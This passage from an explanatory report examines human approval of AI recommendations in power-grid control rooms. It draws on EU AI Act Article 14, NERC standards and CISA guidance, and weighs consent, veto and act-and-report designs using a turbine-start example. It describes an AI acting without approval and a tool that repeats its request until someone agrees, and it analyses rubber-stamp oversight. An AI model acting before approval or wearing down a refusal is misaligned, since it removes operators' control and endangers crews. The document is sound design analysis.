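As of December 2026, the oversight duties do not yet apply. Under the amending law, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The European Union cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development.

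The Commission's examples may also change. Its consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Florence School expected the final guidelines by the end of the year.

High-risk systems already in use before the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So even if GridOptions counted as high-risk, TenneT might have no duty under Article 14 until it redesigned the tool. A company that installs a similar tool in 2028 would have to comply from the first day.

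### The operator's authority in North America

Under NERC's reliability standard TOP-001, a transmission operator must maintain the reliability of its area by its own actions or by issuing operating instructions to others. A power station or distribution company that receives such an instruction must comply unless it physically cannot or complying would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. Another NERC standard, PER-003, requires companies to staff their real-time desks with people who hold a valid NERC certificate, earned by passing an examination.

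A third standard, COM-002, governs how operators give instructions by voice. If an operator tells a substation crew to open breaker 12, the crew repeats the instruction, and the operator confirms or corrects it. If the crew doesn't respond or doesn't understand, the operator can take an alternative action. This is the closest either continent's rules come to a default for when nobody responds, but it applies only after a person has decided to give an instruction. Repeating the instruction also catches only mishearing, so if breaker 12 is the wrong breaker, the crew can repeat the order correctly and still open it.

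NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, and the definition excludes discussion of possible options. An AI recommendation is therefore not an operating instruction, no matter how firmly it is worded. It becomes one only when an operator adopts it and gives the order, and the operator and the company are then responsible for it.

These rules create a problem for the battery alert that European law does not. Following company procedure, the alert requires the shift manager's approval before the turbine starts. But if the grid is about to fail, the company still has a duty to act, and its certified operator may have authority to cut demand without asking anyone. An alert that reads only "shift manager must approve" could lead an operator to wait when waiting is the worst choice. The alert should also list what the operator may do without approval.

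Some people in the industry want to go further and give AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, the same access as operators. NERC's standard CIP-004 requires background checks and training for people with access to critical grid computers. A commentator at Energy Central argues that AI agents should never count as personnel under the standard, because nobody can fully audit a large language model or be sure that a fault in it will not return. The commentator opposes AI control of the grid but accepts other uses of AI in operations.

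### Guidance on AI in control systems

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and partner agencies is more specific about control than either set of binding rules, but it is voluntary. It separates passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences equipment. It suggests that companies feed passive AI's recommendations into their existing process for approving changes. It advises them to limit active control without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. Where AI changes control logic, the agencies want points at which a person can step in, triggered, for example, by a safety threshold or a conflicting reading from another sensor.

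The guidance also makes people responsible for safety, whatever tools they use. It recommends that staff be trained to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, and to know what to do when the output is wrong.

NERC has also written a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, the paper links interest in these tools to the growing complexity of the grid. A white paper can inform companies but, unlike a reliability standard, does not bind them.

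### Seven fields for an approval request

Together, these sources support most of the fields that an approval request needs, though none of them contains the whole list.

| Field | What it should contain | Nearest rule or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One action, with the equipment's usual name | Repeating spoken instructions |
| Who may approve | A role, a deputy, and what the operator may do alone | Operator's duty to act; Article 26 |
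| Deadline | The last moment for the approver's answer | None |
| Evidence | Readings and assumptions that the approver can check | Article 14; CISA guidance |
| Refusal or amendment | A way to say no, or to choose another action | Article 14 |
| Log | Who or what proposed, decided and acted, and when | CISA guidance |
| No answer | What the tool and the operator will do | Alternative action under COM-002 |

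Deadlines need care because the operator and the approver have different ones. In the battery example, the operator's latest decision time is 14:47, which leaves ten minutes for approval. The shift manager has until 14:57, when the turbine must start to be ready by 15:27. If the manager's screen showed 14:47 for a request that arrived at 14:46, the manager might rush the approval or assume it was too late.

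The request might read:

> **START TURBINE 1?** An answer is needed by 14:57.
> **Approver:** shift manager, or the deputy after 14:52.
> **Evidence:** Battery 2 was at 22% at 14:47. It could run out as early as 15:27, leaving 80 MW unsupplied. Turbine 1's status was last confirmed at 06:00.
> **Choices:** Start turbine / Refuse / Cut demand by 40 MW instead.
> **If nobody answers:** The turbine stays off. At 14:57 the operator will order the demand cut, which needs no approval. Load shedding stays armed.

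The third choice lets the manager amend the action instead of only approving or rejecting it. If the tool has not tested the amended action, such as a cut of 60 MW, it should recalculate and show the result before anyone carries out that action.

The default in the last line leaves more time to start the turbine. Suppose the battery holds the lower of the estimated charges and would run out at 15:27. A demand cut ordered at 14:57 takes effect at 15:07 and halves the battery's output, so the battery lasts until about 15:46 and the turbine can be started as late as 15:16. A good default can therefore leave time to act after a missed deadline. This one works only because the operator has authority to order the cut, which the company must settle in advance.

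The log should be stored separately so that it does not take up space on the screen. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend keeping a timestamped record of the AI's inputs and outputs, and giving the AI an identity distinct from those of users and other machines. If the AI sent its commands through the operator's account, the log would show that the operator had started the turbine. The distinction could also matter in court. The Florence School notes that the AI Act has no rules on who pays after an accident, and that claims for network damage caused by a faulty AI may depend on national law.

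### Consent, veto, or act and report

Designers can choose among three rules for what the AI does when nobody responds. Under a consent rule, it acts only after somebody approves. Under a veto rule, it announces an action and carries it out at a set time unless somebody objects. Under the third rule, it acts at once and reports afterwards.

The first case assumes that the recommendation is right but the shift manager is on another call and answers at 15:10. We leave out the demand cut for now to compare the arrangements fairly.

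| Arrangement | Turbine starts | Turbine ready | Result if the battery runs out at 15:27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 15:10 | 15:40 | 80 MW unsupplied for 13 minutes |
| Veto by 14:57 | 14:57 | 15:27 | No gap, but no margin |
| Act and report | 14:10 | 14:40 | No gap |

Consent does worst here, but much of its apparent weakness comes from having no plan for what to do if no reply comes. If the operator orders the demand cut at 14:57 as the default, the battery lasts until 15:46 and the turbine is ready at 15:40.

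Now suppose the recommendation is wrong because a crew began repairing the turbine at 09:00 and the AI is still using its 06:00 status. Under consent, a manager who knows about the crew refuses and chooses the demand cut. If the manager is on another call and doesn't respond, the turbine stays off. Under a veto, the same lack of response lets the AI send a start command at 14:57 to a machine that people are working on. Only the crew's lock on the controls protects them. If the AI acts and then reports, it sends the command at 14:10, before anyone can object. The one advantage is that the failed start is discovered with at least 77 minutes left to find another remedy.

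A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, L the loss if the AI fails to take a correct action, and H the harm if it takes a wrong one. When nobody answers, the expected costs are:

consent: (1 − p) × L

veto: p × H

Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong and a missed action does 100 points of harm. If the operator doesn't respond, no action is taken under consent, and the average harm is 90 points. Under a veto, the action goes ahead. If a wrong action only wastes fuel, doing 5 points of harm, the average is 0.5 and the veto is far better. If a wrong action splits a substation at a bad moment and cuts off a town, doing 2,000 points of harm, the average is 200 and consent is better. At this error rate, consent is better when a wrong action does more than nine times the harm of a missed one.

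How often the approver is silent doesn't affect which arrangement is better, because it multiplies the expected harms of both equally. The calculation assumes that approvers who answer always judge correctly, and that approvers are as likely to be silent about bad advice as about good. It also needs a value for p, which a company can hardly know for a new tool and rare events. Consent is the safer starting point for any action that could injure someone or is hard to reverse.

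A company can also apply different arrangements to different parts of one action. The tool could phone the power station at 14:10, without waiting for approval, to ask whether the turbine is available, which would have revealed the crew. The manager would still decide whether to start the turbine.

### Experiments on consent and veto

Automation researchers call the first two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared both with manual control in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve participants supervised one, two or four simulated uncrewed aircraft searching for targets. For some participants the decision aid was always right. For others it was wrong 5 percent of the time, and they weren't told this beforehand. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both management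 by exception and manual control. The effects on workload, situation awareness and trust depended on the number of aircraft and the reliability of the aid.

This supports consent where people have time to give it, but there were only twelve participants, and the task differs greatly from running a grid. Each person also sees only a handful of errors when the aid is wrong one time in 20.

Consent does not guarantee a considered decision either. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked professional pilots in a simulator to judge actions that an automated system proposed. The researchers varied the time pressure, the display and the type of conflict hidden in the proposals. Pilots often consented without noticing the conflict. Because they were professionals judging proposals in their own field, their errors are a better warning for control rooms than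 students' errors would be.

Some Turin participants overlooked the button for acknowledging the AI's advice. This is another argument against the veto, which would have treated each oversight as permission. None of these experiments compared consent with veto among grid operators or with half-hour deadlines. The veto may work better with a half-hour deadline than it did with the aircraft because operators have more time to object, but it may also work worse because they have more time to forget.

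### When approval becomes routine

Suppose a shift manager receives 200 requests from a tool in a year and only two are wrong. A manager who approves all of them without reading them is right 99 percent of the time, and looks quick and cooperative until one of the two wrong requests does damage. Approving requests this way adds delay and puts a person's name on the mistake without preventing it.

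*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Article 14 relies on human oversight without evidence that it works. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and reached a similar conclusion. He argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking that such policies expect, so oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. Article 14's requirement that people remain aware of over-reliance is a weak answer, because a manager can know about the tendency and still be unable to tell which two of the 200 requests are wrong.

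One response is to request approval less often. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose grading an AI's authority by risk. It could handle low-risk routine tasks alone, propose actions under supervision at moderate risk, and only support a human decision at high risk. In a control room, a transformer's voltage controller could keep making small adjustments by itself, while splitting a substation would always need approval. The shift manager might then receive ten requests a year instead of 200, and could treat each as unusual. But risk depends on the state of the grid as well as the type of action. Opening a busbar coupler may be harmless when every line is in service but dangerous when one is out, so the tool would have to grade the action each time, and it could get the grade wrong.

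Approvers also need time to judge. Liu and Xu say meaningful human control includes the ability to make informed choices within an adequate period. A request that reaches the manager at 14:55 with a 14:57 deadline does not allow that, even if the manager answers. A company can check its logs for approvals given too quickly. Managers who regularly approve 60-word requests two seconds after opening them are probably not reading them, though an operator may have explained the situation by phone beforehand.

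The third reply concerns authority. Liu and Xu hold that humans have control only if a person's refusal changes the outcome. If the manager refuses the turbine start and the tool repeats the request every minute until somebody agrees, the refusal has little effect. The power to refuse also has little effect if managers expect blame for every refusal that turns out badly and none for approvals. The task force on the 2003 blackout saw the same problem with load shedding, and recommended that operators who shed load under approved guidelines be protected from liability and retaliation. Grid companies could extend that protection to people who refuse an AI's advice for a stated reason.

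These replies are sensible but largely untested in control rooms. Green would require an organisation to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts the system. A grid company could test this in its simulator by counting how many deliberately wrong requests its managers refuse. If the managers approve nearly all of them, the company should not count their approval as a safeguard. It could instead limit what the tool may do, or have a second program check each plan against the live state of the grid.

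### Protection that cannot wait for approval

Some events happen too fast for human approval. A protective relay typically detects a short circuit and opens the breaker in about a tenth of a second, while a manager needs several seconds to read even the first line of a request. Waiting for consent would let the fault destroy equipment or spread, and nobody could use a veto in time.

New kinds of demand are making such events more common. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) describes a highest-level alert, issued on 4 May 2026, about computational loads such as data centres. NERC had observed large customers cut their demand and power oscillate strongly within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". The alert sets out seven essential actions on subjects such as studies, commissioning, protection and control.

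People still approve this kind of protection, but they do so months before it is used. Engineers choose the frequency at which a relay will disconnect customers, test the setting in simulations, and agree it with neighbouring companies. An AI could propose settings for the engineers to review, and they would have weeks to find a mistake.

The need for speed therefore supports automatic protection, but only weakly supports letting an AI decide in the moment. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial control. A relay with a fixed setting is also easier to test than a model whose output may change with its data.

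The protection should not depend on the AI's data either. Load shedding triggered by frequency measured at the substation will still work if the battery's charge reading freezes, the AI miscalculates the deadline and the shift manager approves the wrong plan. If the same charge reading triggered the load shedding, one frozen value could cause the forecast, the approval and the protection to fail together.
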